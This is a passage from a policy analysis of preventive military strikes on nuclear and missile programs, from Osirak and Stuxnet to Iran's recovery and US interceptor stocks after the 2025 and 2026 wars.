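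The claim that Israel's raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by a decade is unproven, because Iraq's technical difficulties might have caused the same delay without it. The opposite claim, that the raid brought a bomb closer, is also unproven, because it depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor in the middle of a war. It is clearer that the raid left other governments able to see much less of the program.

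### Why Syria did not rebuild

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with help from North Korea. Like Osirak, it had not yet started up. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more about the site, and it is not known to have built another reactor.

Syria had fewer resources for rebuilding than Iraq. It depended on a foreign partner for the reactor, and the raid exposed that partnership. Syria also denied that the building had been a reactor, so it could hardly ask anyone to replace it. The policy brief suggests that states at such an early stage may be unable to afford rebuilding and may struggle to find a willing supplier.

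The Syrian case is weak evidence of how long a determined rebuilding effort would have taken. Civil war broke out in 2011, less than four years after the raid, and the government lost control of the area around al-Kibar for several years. In *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, Scott Silverstone (2016) warns that a preventive attack can push its target to redouble its efforts. That did not happen in Syria, although the war makes it impossible to know what the government would have tried in peacetime.

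### Centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while sending normal readings to the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran made its own centrifuges and replaced the lost ones within months.

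The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the Stuxnet worm may not have set back Iran's nuclear program at all. The evidence that it broke centrifuges is circumstantial, since Iran's early machines often failed without sabotage. Iran's ability to enrich uranium also grew while the worm was supposedly doing damage. She thought the worm's discovery may even have helped Iran by making it more careful about security.

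Growth alone does not show that the attack failed, because the program might have grown faster without it, and nobody can measure that difference reliably. But even if the worm destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, about a ninth of the total, Iran could replace them within months. That would be a small delay in a program that had already been running for years.

The attackers also lost much of their advantage when security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 and published the software flaws it exploited. Iran could then look for the worm and remove it. A sabotage tool of this kind may have to be redesigned once the target has found it, whereas a bomber can fly the same mission again a month later.

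### What a larger set of attacks shows

After the 2007 raid on Syria, Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps began listing every known attack on nuclear facilities since 1941. They analyzed the consequences of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, asking whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They considered indirect effects as well as physical damage, since a raid may, for example, make foreign suppliers less willing to help.

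Peacetime attacks caused delays, but fairly modest ones. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. These findings do not support either side of the debate very strongly.

The peacetime result is based on only two strikes, the Israeli raids on Osirak and al-Kibar. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count no other peacetime strikes since 1941. They exclude the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, presumably because these were part of a continuing conflict. In both raids, Israel hit a single unfinished reactor that the target country could not have built without foreign help. Wartime attacks were more numerous, but several were repeat attacks on the same site. The Allies attacked Vemork several times, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power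 station at Bushehr in the 1980s.

Any judgment about delay also depends on a guess about what the target would have done without the attack. Careful scholars disagree widely about Osirak, for example, even with access to the memoirs of the people who ran the program.

A further difficulty is that governments choose which programs to attack. Fuhrmann describes many plans that leaders considered and then dropped. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy looked at ways of attacking Chinese nuclear sites. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. In 1994, American officials considered bombing North Korean sites. In several of these cases, leaders feared a larger war or international condemnation.

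A government is more likely to attack when it expects the attack to work, for instance because the program depends on one exposed building. The raids on Osirak and al-Kibar therefore probably caused longer delays than similar raids would have caused to the programs that nobody attacked.

Selection bias can also make strikes look worse than they are. Fuhrmann and Kreps's companion study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers attacks that states carried out or seriously considered. It found that states are more likely to attack when they believe the other side might use nuclear weapons or act aggressively in other ways. A government that frightens its neighbours this much might have expanded its program even without being bombed, so observers who see the program grow after a raid may wrongly blame the raid. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which of the two biases is larger.

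### What made recovery fast or slow

The programs that recovered fastest could make their own equipment. Iran built its own centrifuges, and German firms had designed the plants they were repairing. Iraq and Syria could not build a reactor without foreign help, so a single raid ended each project. The 2011 policy brief concludes that a state that has mastered the technology will rebuild faster than one still doing research. This is probably why Robert Gates, the former US defense secretary, expected an attack on Iran to delay its program by no more than one or two years, as Silverstone reports.

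Cutting off a foreign supplier helps only if the target cannot find another. France refused to rebuild Osirak, which ended the reactor project, but Iraq continued its program with centrifuge technology from West Germany and uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. For Germany, by contrast, no other plant could replace Vemork at the time.

Spare parts and idle machines also shorten a recovery, and more of them often survive bombing than photographs of ruined buildings suggest. The German air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942, before the attacks on aircraft factories, and 39,807 in 1944. An attacker that judges its success by damage to buildings will therefore tend to overestimate the recovery time and return too late.

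Dispersal increases the number of attacks required and may hide the sites altogether. German managers dispersed factories during the bombing, and after losing Osirak, Iraq dispersed its sites in advance of further attacks. The thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* describes the result as a one-time benefit for Israel, since later strikes would face scattered or hardened targets and poorer intelligence. Fuhrmann and Kreps made the same point about Iran in 2012 and added that Iran had the skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly.

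A fast recovery matters less if the attacker can return just as fast. Leuna's workers could restart the plant in days, but the bombers often came back within two weeks. The Americans could not return to Schweinfurt because of their losses, and Israel could not return to Iraq's program because it did not know where to strike. Outside the Second World War, none of the five cases involved a long series of bombing raids on the same program, so they offer little direct evidence about a standing strike policy in peacetime.

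The cases also suggest a limit to the advice to wait until a facility is almost finished, as Trump did with the Iranian radar. Israel did roughly that at Osirak and al-Kibar, destroying reactors that had not yet started up. But those reactors were so hard to replace because Iraq and Syria were still beginners at making material for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the successful attacks came well before a nuclear threat was imminent, when international law offers the least support for using force. If the attacker waits until the rival's own engineers can build such a facility, destroying it gains much less time.

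## How much of Iran's nuclear and missile programs has returned since June 2025?

Iran could make its own centrifuges and missiles long before June 2025, so the earlier cases suggest that both programs should have recovered quickly from bombing. The missile program had partly recovered by early December 2026. Vilches Arguello reported that Israel estimated in November that Iran had more than 1,700 missiles able to reach Israel, about two-thirds of the number before the 2026 war. A Western official told Bloomberg that Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half the prewar rate (The Times of Israel, *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*). The nuclear program is harder to judge. Iran has not visibly repaired its bombed enrichment plants, but inspectors have lost track of the uranium it had already enriched.

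### From the twelve-day war to December 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and bombed it for twelve days. The United States also struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles at Israel, according to a Washington institute close to the Israeli military (cited in Gambrell 2025, *AP report*).

On 29 December 2025, President Trump said the United States would support new Israeli strikes if Iran continued with its missiles, and threatened to act "immediately" if Iran began to rebuild its nuclear program (Davenport 2026, *Trump Threatens New Military Action Against Iran*). On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on 2 March, and the United States began a naval blockade on 13 April, according to National Herald's *Iran's navy chief signals action against US naval blockade*.

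A ceasefire in April ended the main bombing campaign. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding and sent negotiators to Switzerland. Trump announced that the blockade was over and that Iran had agreed to nuclear inspections, but Tehran said it had no plans to let inspectors into the damaged sites (Shalvey, 2026, *Trump says 'no further Naval Blockade,' saying Iran agreed to nuclear inspections*). By 14 July, the United States had resumed its strikes and its blockade. *US completes latest round of strikes* (Brennan and El-Bawab, 2026) described the new exchanges as relatively limited and mostly about the strait.

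American strikes continued into the autumn, including the September attack on the half-built radar. On 8 October, Trump promised not to attack before the November elections, and on 9 November he said the war was "effectively over" militarily. By 4 December, he was saying it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The blockade was still in force, and Iran refused to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions.

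The two wars were eight months apart. Israel and the United States stopped attacking Iran's missile and drone industries in April 2026, according to *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026). By early December, those industries had had almost another eight months to recover.

### The bombed enrichment plants

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three uranium-enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Governments disagreed about how far this had set the program back. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was one to two years, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission spoke of many years. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program.

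These estimates can differ partly because they measure different things. Iran would need a long time to replace plants with thousands of centrifuges, but it might need much less time to enrich an existing stock of uranium a little further in a small hidden plant.

On 27 October 2026, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged facilities. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported that he was referring to the damage from both wars. Sixteen months without observed repairs does not necessarily support the longer estimates of delay, because those estimates are of how long Iran would need if it tried to rebuild, and it may have decided not to try while American and Israeli aircraft could return at any time.

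Iran has done some work at these sites. A satellite image from 1 February 2026, published by The Jerusalem Post, shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Isfahan. *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reports that Iran also buried the three tunnel entrances there and strengthened two entrances to Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. This work does not necessarily contradict Grossi, because burying an entrance protects whatever is inside without restoring any enrichment, and the roof prevents satellites from showing whether the work beneath it is repair or only salvage.

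### "Not rebuilt" and "cannot be seen"

Grossi's statement covers only buildings that his agency already knew about and can watch from above, not any plant that Iran has kept secret or what is happening inside tunnels. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025. Murphy reports that in the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

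The count of three enrichment plants leaves out a fourth. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when Israel began bombing. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, which were among the targets. But the IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

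The IAEA has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so if Iran still has the whole stock and can enrich it further, it has material for about ten. Some or all of the stock may be under rubble, or Iran may have moved it.

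Finding no repairs at the known plants can even raise the estimated probability of a secret program. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 50% chance that Iran has stopped enriching for now, a 25% chance that it is repairing the known plants and a 25% chance that it is building a hidden one. If satellite images rule out repairs, the chance that Iran has stopped rises to 67% and the chance of a hidden plant rises to 33%. The analyst cannot use the images to tell which is true if hidden work leaves no trace above ground.

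According to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges and centrifuge parts into Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2025. Trump said in July 2026 that he might bomb the site. Iran is also building a large complex inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz, where work began in December 2025 and has gone unusually fast. The Institute for Science and International Security examined images of the complex but could not tell what it was for, according to Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* (2026). It might hold missiles or other weapons, though the institute did not rule out a nuclear purpose.

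None of this is direct evidence that Iran is enriching uranium again. At the start of 2026, Davenport said Iran did not appear to be enriching, but she noted that the ban on inspections made this harder to assess. The United States has since offered up to $20 million for information about the program's facilities, equipment and staff, which suggests that its own information has gaps.

Iran has a military reason to keep inspectors out. Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for its atomic energy organisation, argued in December 2025 that letting inspectors into a bombed site could give sensitive information to the country's enemies. Iran accuses the IAEA of passing on such information before the June attacks, though it has presented no evidence. Whatever Iran's real motives, the argument is more persuasive while the United States and Israel threaten to strike again. A standing strike policy therefore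 makes it harder to get the inspections that would show whether and when a strike is needed.

### Counting the missiles

Published estimates of Iran's missile stock count different types of missiles, so they are easy to misread. *Iran* (Alma Center, 2026), from an Israeli research institute, gives the Israeli military's figure of 2,500 for February 2026 but cautions that it may include only missiles able to reach Israel. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) gives a range of 2,500 to 6,000 for missiles of all types. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) reports a low-confidence American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 for November.

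| Date | Ballistic missiles held | Who made the estimate | Types counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the June 2025 war | 2,500, later revised to 3,000 | Israeli military | Unclear |
| Before the February 2026 war | 2,500 | Israeli military | Possibly only those able to reach Israel |
| Before the February 2026 war | 2,500–6,000 | Range reported by Sullivan | All types |
| After the main 2026 campaign | 500 or 1,000 | Rival estimates | Able to reach Israel |
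| November 2026 | Over 1,700 | Israeli assessment | Able to reach Israel |
| November 2026 | At least 1,700 | Western official | Range not stated |
| November 2026 | 1,500–2,500 | US officials | Range not stated |

The figures for the first war are roughly consistent. If Iran started with 3,000 missiles and fired 574, it had about 2,430 left, minus the "hundreds" that Israel destroyed on the ground. To have 2,500 eight months later, Iran would have needed to make about 47 a month if Israel destroyed 300, or 97 a month if Israel destroyed 700. The Israeli military said Iran was making dozens a month. But some Israeli officials claimed in 2025 that about half the arsenal was gone, in which case Iran would have needed to make 125 a month.

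The figures for the second war are inconsistent if they count the same missiles. Bloomberg estimated that Iran fired at least 2,200 ballistic missiles between 28 February and November 2026. If Iran had started with 2,500, at most 300 would have been left. Making 50 a month since April would have added about 350, bringing the total to about 650 even if bombing had destroyed none. The November estimates are more than 1,000 higher than that.

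Most of the gap disappears if the 2,500 excludes shorter-range missiles. Iran fired just over 500 missiles at Israel during the main campaign, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Still Holds More Than 1,000 Missiles Capable of Reaching Israel*. It had fired almost 1,200 at the Gulf states by 30 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026), but many of those could have been unable to reach Israel. Subtracting only the 500 leaves about 2,000 long-range missiles. Iran could have ended up with 1,700 if, for example, bombing destroyed 650 of these and factories made 350 more.

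This explanation still conflicts with the estimates made soon after the main campaign. The Jerusalem Post reported in August that officials had been debating whether Iran had kept closer to 500 or 1,000 missiles able to reach Israel. To get from 1,000 in April to 1,700 in November, Iran would have had to add 100 a month, twice the reported rate of production. From 500, it would have had to add about 170 a month. The earlier estimates were probably too low, perhaps because they left out missiles that were trapped in tunnels until Iran dug them out. Russian deliveries, if the reports are right, could explain some of the difference.

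Iran's stock before the war may also have been much larger than 2,500. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* cites American assessments that Iran kept 70% of its prewar missiles. Iran had fired about 1,700 at Israel and the Gulf states by the start of April. If those were at most 30% of the original stock, Iran must have started with at least 5,700, near the top of Sullivan's range. The Soufan Center (2026) also thought American and Israeli intelligence had probably underestimated the arsenal.

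### How many does Iran make each month?

The disagreement about production began before the first war. In June 2025, an American intelligence official put Iran's output at 50 ballistic missiles a month, while Israeli estimates were around 240. Parkin, in *Always Be Casting*, tried to explain the difference by counting the concrete pits where Iran makes solid-fuel rocket motors. Workers mix powdered fuel and oxidiser with a binder, pour the mixture into a motor casing in a pit and heat it for days until it hardens. This is the slowest step, so it sets a limit on output:

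motors per month = number of pits × (31 / days to harden)

With 44 pits and ten days for each motor, Iran could make 136 motors a month. Parkin's upper estimate was 217. Israel seems to have counted new pits at the Shahroud plant in the northeast, though they had yet to add much to production. The American figure was lower than Parkin's result even without those pits, so it was probably an estimate of actual production rather than capacity.

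By early 2026, the Israeli and American figures were closer. Israeli data put output at about 100 missiles a month, according to Ynet's *Israel racing to curb Iran missile surge*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in March that Iran was making more than 100 a month, although *Marco Rubio on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that he was referring to short-range missiles. Iran's output had doubled since the first war by the American figures but was less than half of what Israel had expected by the Israeli figures, so the published numbers do not show whether the first war reduced Iran's production.

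The choice of production estimate also affects how much the first war seems to have achieved. The Israeli military said it had prevented Iran from making at least 1,500 missiles, according to JNS. Over eight months, that is about 190 a month in addition to the dozens Iran did make. This is plausible only if Iran would otherwise have reached something like the Israeli estimate of 240 a month. At the American estimate of 50 a month, Iran would have made only 400 in that time.

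After the second war, Israel thought Iran was about 800 long-range missiles short of its prewar stock. Replacing them would take 16 months at 50 a month, until about March 2028, or eight months at the prewar rate of 100 a month. Both figures assume that Iran fires none of its missiles, receives none from abroad and makes only types that can reach Israel. Replacement could well take longer than 16 months, since the estimated production rate was "up to" 50 a month.

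### Which stages of production came back first?

Iran recovered missiles fastest where it only had to dig them out. A CNN investigation cited by the Soufan Center found that bombing had hit 77% of the visible tunnel entrances at Iran's missile sites, but activity there resumed quickly. According to American intelligence reports, Iran cleared entrances and returned sites to full operation within hours.

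Missile assembly resumed next. By late May 2026, Israeli officials were warning that Iran had restarted limited production with surviving parts and assembly lines and was rebuilding faster than they had expected, according to The Algemeiner (2026). In November, the Alma Center reported that Iran had largely preserved its ability to assemble missiles. Earlier stages of production, especially of raw materials, engine parts and warheads, were still at low levels.

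The second war damaged much more of Iran's missile supply chain than the first. In June 2025, Israel concentrated on the buildings that housed the large mixers for solid fuel. Gambrell reported that within three months Iran was repairing those buildings at Parchin and Shahroud, though it probably still lacked the mixers. Lamson counts more than 40 ballistic missile sites struck from 2024 to 2026. These sites made guidance systems, engines, warheads, airframes and launchers. Israel and the United States also bombed producers of carbon fibre, steel and aluminium, and universities that helped design missiles.

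Lamson thinks Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from parts made before the war, but would have to rebuild the industry to sustain production or develop better weapons. An output of 50 missiles a month therefore does not mean that half the industry has recovered. If Iran had parts for 600 missiles, for instance, it would run out after a year at that rate, still 200 short of replacing the missing 800. Its output would then fall unless it had restored the earlier stages of production or found parts elsewhere.

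Iran already buys some of what it needs abroad. According to Croucher, its agents order chemicals, carbon fibre, sensors and machine tools through brokers and front companies, often in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates or Turkey, so the manufacturer may never learn who the customer is. The US Treasury says one network had bought hundreds of tons of propellant ingredients since 2023. Sanctions and the blockade are meant to restrict this trade, so they are closer to Keohane and Zeckhauser's tool of slowing a stock's growth between culls.

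Missiles also need launchers, and Iran has few of them. Kasapoğlu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute in Washington, expects this shortage and the separate supply chains for solid-fuel and liquid-fuel missiles to affect the pace of recovery. He expects drones to recover much faster because Iran makes them in small, scattered workshops.

### The move underground

Iran's missile bases survived the first war largely because they were underground. The Alma Center examined satellite images of the large launch bases and concluded that the damage above ground had put them out of use only temporarily. Most missile factories, by contrast, were on the surface.

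A Foreign Policy Research Institute study cited by Vilches Arguello found that since the second war Iran has also been tunnelling at Parchin, Khojir and Shahroud, its three known plants for making solid-fuel motors. The study estimated that Iran could resume production in about a year if it concentrated on one site and obtained the necessary equipment. Shortages of parts from other damaged factories could delay production further.

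Experts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, think an attack on an underground plant may require hitting the same point several times, knowing the layout inside and returning repeatedly to prevent repairs. Real Clear Defense (2026) argued that the prospect of further war gives Iran more reason to dig deeper. Digging also takes money and machinery that Iran could have used for missiles, so moving underground probably slows the current recovery but would speed up recovery from a future attack.

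Iran has protected other military sites in the same way. At Taleghan 2, an explosives-testing site at Parchin, it built a new facility and then covered it with concrete. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) reported in *Imagery Update* that the building was no longer recognisable from above by January 2026.

On 10 November, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released footage of what they called a new underground "missile city", though outsiders could not confirm that it was new. American analysts thought the footage suggested that Iran was still making missiles and developing new variants, but they could not tell how much of its stockpile it had rebuilt, according to World Israel News' *Iran developing new missiles as regime weighs military action* (2026).

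### How long is Iran's recovery time?

Parts of Iran's programs have recovered at different speeds. Iran could reopen a tunnel in hours and restart some missile assembly within weeks. If the Israeli figures are right, its missile stock did not return to 3,000 in the eight months between the wars. Its largest missile plants were still not operating more than seven months after the April ceasefire. Recovery at the bombed enrichment plants had not visibly begun after 17 months.

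The difference between the two programs is probably partly Iran's choice. In late 2025, the analyst Greg Brew told Iran International that Iran was more likely to rebuild its missiles first because reviving the nuclear program carried much higher political and military risks. Iran also needed missiles to retaliate if it was attacked again. Fear of another strike may therefore have held back the nuclear program while speeding up the missile program.

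American, Israeli and independent assessments still disagree about the missile industry. In April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran could no longer build missiles, and he repeated in September that its defence industry was destroyed. Western officials told Bloomberg in October that Iran had preserved its factories and could make more missiles rapidly. Lamson's account lies between these and seems the most plausible, because it explains how a badly damaged industry can still produce new missiles.

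The US, Israeli and Iranian governments all have reasons to exaggerate. The White House wants to show that its campaign worked. *Israel on high alert over Iran* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Israeli leaders were pressing Washington for another campaign and citing the speed of Iran's rebuilding. Iran wants to deter an attack, and its foreign minister claimed in late 2025 that its missile power already exceeded prewar levels, while Israel estimated that Iran's missile stock was well below them.

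The uncertainty is large enough to affect when an attacker would strike. Suppose that Israel planned to attack again once Iran had 2,500 missiles, and that the American estimate for November counted the same types. Iran had already reached that number if the top of the estimate was right, but if the bottom was right, it was 1,000 missiles short and would need another 20 months at 50 a month.

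## What have the repeated rounds against Iran cost, and has the fighting widened?

The June 2025 war lasted twelve days. The war that began in February 2026 opened with a 39-day campaign, according to Park's CSIS analysis, *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, and the two sides were still exchanging fire more than nine months after it started. The later war also reached more countries. In June 2025, Iran attacked Israel and then fired at one American air base in Qatar, in what CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* describes as choreographed retaliation. In the first five weeks of the 2026 war, Iran struck at least seven American bases in five Gulf states, according to Scanlon's *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026).

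The economic effects also lasted longer. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 and announced in July that it had closed the strait again, according to the Associated Press' *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack* (2026). RAND's *America's Least Bad Option in Iran* (2026) reported that by October the war had cost the United States tens of billions of dollars and helped push US inflation to a level last seen in 2023. On 4 December, oil was still well over 30% more expensive than before the war, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

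| Measure | June 2025 | From February 2026 | Source and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 days | 39 days of heavy bombing, then intermittent fighting into December | Park for the 39 days |
| Missiles and drones Iran fired | 550 to 574 ballistic missiles | At least 2,200 ballistic missiles and 4,900 drones by November | CSIS took the 550 from press reports; The Times of Israel relays Bloomberg's estimate for 2026 |
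| Countries Iran attacked | Israel, Qatar | Israel, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq | Scanlon and RAND; in the Gulf, the list reflects attacks on American bases |
| American military casualties | None reported | 15 killed, more than 800 wounded by October | RAND |
| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Ships cross under American protection, and Iran attacks some of them | CBS News; Washington calls the strait open, and Iran calls it closed |
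| Oil price | Brief rise | Above $100 a barrel at times | RAND, for the US spot price |

Iran fired about 48 ballistic missiles a day in June 2025 and about 50 a day in the first month of the 2026 war, but in 2026 it kept firing for longer and at more countries. The casualty figures cover only American forces, and they must reflect a small part of the human cost because most of the bombs fell on Iran.

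### The interceptor problem

Each round also uses up the interceptors that stop the target's retaliation. The United States relies on three main kinds against ballistic missiles. Patriots protect bases and cities by hitting missiles at lower altitudes, THAAD interceptors hit them higher up as they descend, and warships fire SM-3s.

In June 2025, American forces reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, mostly to defend Israel. The THAAD figure is uncertain. Arms Control Wonk's *Exhaustion and Inflection* put the minimum at 39, already more than the 32 the United States planned to buy in the following fiscal year. CSIS considered a range of 100 to 250, or 20% to 50% of all THAAD interceptors ever delivered to the US inventory. The SM-3s, together with 12 fired in October 2024, came to nearly a fifth of total deliveries. Some Pentagon officials worried that the SM-3s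 had destroyed fewer missiles than expected, according to TWZ's *150 THAAD Ballistic Missile Interceptors Fired By U.S*.

The United States therefore began the 2026 war short of interceptors. In late December 2025, the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, warned that stocks for Patriot and THAAD would remain low until 2030, as CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reported. The war began two months later and used at least 1,000 Patriots, at about $4 million each. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts THAAD use at 190 to 290, at $15.5 million each. Together these interceptors cost roughly $7 billion to $8.5 billion, which the United States can afford, but it cannot buy replacements quickly. The time it needs is simple to calculate:

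restocking time = interceptors used in a round / interceptors delivered in a year

The U.S. supply of Patriot interceptors depends mostly on how many the country keeps. Manufacturers make about 650 a year, and about half go to allies. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the United States received only 172 in fiscal year 2026.

| Interceptor and war | Number used | Deliveries a year | Restocking time |
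|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD, June 2025 | 150 | 96, the present rate of production | 1.6 years |
| THAAD, 2026 | 190–290 | 96 | 2 to 3 years |
| Patriot, 2026 | 1,000 | 172, as in fiscal 2026 | 5.8 years |
| Patriot, 2026 | 1,000 | 325, half of production | 3.1 years |
| Patriot, 2026 | 1,000 | 650, all of production | 1.5 years |
| Patriot, 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000, the manufacturer's planned capacity | 6 months |

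If every round uses this many interceptors, an attacker that strikes more often than it can restock will eventually run out, however large its stock. The two wars on Iran were eight months apart, which is shorter than any restocking time in the table except the one based on future capacity. If the United States keeps half of all Patriots, it needs more than three years to restock. Iran might replace its missing long-range missiles in about 16 months and so be ready for another round well before its attackers.

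The need for interceptors also weakens Keohane and Zeckhauser's case for waiting until the target has almost recovered, because the cost of an operation is no longer fixed but rises with the target's missile stock. A larger stock allows more retaliation, which takes more interceptors to stop. In the 2026 war, defenders used roughly one Patriot for every two Iranian ballistic missiles. At that ratio, the missiles Iran makes in a year at its present rate would require about 270 Patriots, a little less than the US share of production. At Iran's prewar rate, they would require about 545. The ratio is crude, because other interceptors stopped many of the missiles, but it suggests that an attacker short of interceptors should strike factories and launchers early.

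Estimates of how many interceptors the US has left differ. Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* gives CSIS's estimate that Patriots had fallen from 2,330 to between 759 and 827, and THAAD interceptors from 452 to between 234 and 278. In December, citing *The New York Times*, the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *تراجع مخزون صواريخ أمريكية مخصصة للتصدي للمسيرات الإيرانية* said the Pentagon had used more than 1,500 Patriots and had just under 1,700 left. Both accounts put the number of Patriots used at about 1,500, so they probably differ on the number left because they start from different prewar stocks.

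Another round is still possible. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes how Iran's air defences failed in June 2025. Attacking aircraft can therefore use cheap guided bombs, which the United States has in large numbers. Park thought in May that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of the war with Iran. In August, ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) reported analysts' view that full-scale war was still an option. The shortage matters more for a possible war with China, in which the United States would need the same interceptors. The United States could also ration them, but Park notes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that this means taking more risks with incoming missiles. How soon the United States can strike again therefore depends on how much danger it will accept elsewhere.

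For now, the time it takes to restock interceptors probably limits how often the United States can sustain strikes. That limit may loosen around 2029, when the first of the 3,203 Patriot interceptors in the Pentagon's latest budget request should arrive.

### What Iran learned about retaliation

By late March 2026, Iran was launching over 90% fewer missiles and drones than at the start of the war, according to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. But the remaining attacks increasingly hit equipment that American aircraft depend on. Iran damaged five refuelling tankers at a base in Saudi Arabia on 13 March and a radar surveillance plane at the same base two weeks later. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center told Scanlon that Iran seemed to be targeting radars, tankers and surveillance aircraft deliberately. If so, counting launches would understate how much harm Iran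 could still do.

The strait gave Iran an easier way to retaliate. CSIS's Yacoubian thinks Iran copied the method from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked ships in the Red Sea. As Noll (2026) explains in *Trump's Iran strategy*, a weakened Iran can keep this up because the United States has to make the passage reliably safe, whereas Iran only has to convince shipowners that it is dangerous.

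The American escorts have restored much of the oil trade through the Strait of Hormuz but have not ended the threat to ships. Oil shipments had almost returned to prewar levels in October, at 15 to 16 million barrels a day, then fell to about 13 million in early November, according to Rystad Energy estimates relayed by AVDD in *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*. The causes included attacks on ships and disruption to a Saudi pipeline. The shipping data firm Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. Exports of liquefied gas, refined fuels and fertiliser had recovered less than oil by October. Iran has reportedly also asked for about $1 a barrel, or $2 million a tanker, for safe passage, so a strike policy meant to weaken Iran could leave it with a new source of income.

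By early December, the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz was the heaviest since the summer. American forces were shooting down about a dozen Iranian drones a day and had hit several air-defence sites, according to The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly*. The report, based on what American officials told *The New York Times*, added that Iranian officials privately did not want to restart an all-out war. So both sides seem to be keeping the fighting limited, though it is much heavier than in the months after June 2025.

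Other conflicts have grown alongside the war on Iran. Saudi Arabia is fighting the Houthis, who have attacked it with missiles and drones, and Pakistan is sending troops to help defend it. The Saudi-Houthi conflict has its own history, so the war on Iran cannot explain all of it.

### Why was the 2026 war so much wider?

Israel and the United States changed their targets between rounds. In June 2025 they concentrated on nuclear sites and killed senior officials. On the first day of the 2026 war, they killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, who had ruled Iran since 1989, and they then bombed police as well as military installations. Nuclear sites were a smaller part of the opening attacks. FDD's *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve* (2026) counted four strikes on them in the first week, apparently all Israeli. In September, the Americans hit radars, air defences and mine-laying equipment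 near the strait. The strait had been open before February, so they were now trying to reduce a threat to shipping that the war had produced.

The first round may have led to the wider war. Iran was rebuilding its missiles and air defences, and according to Takeyh, Israel believed Iran would build a nuclear weapon only once those defences made it feel secure. Israel also said Iran had moved weapons work to a hidden site called Minzadehei after June 2025. This explains why Israel wanted to strike again, but not why the strikes were so extensive, since Katz's enforcement plan of July 2025 had called for small attacks on whatever Iran rebuilt.

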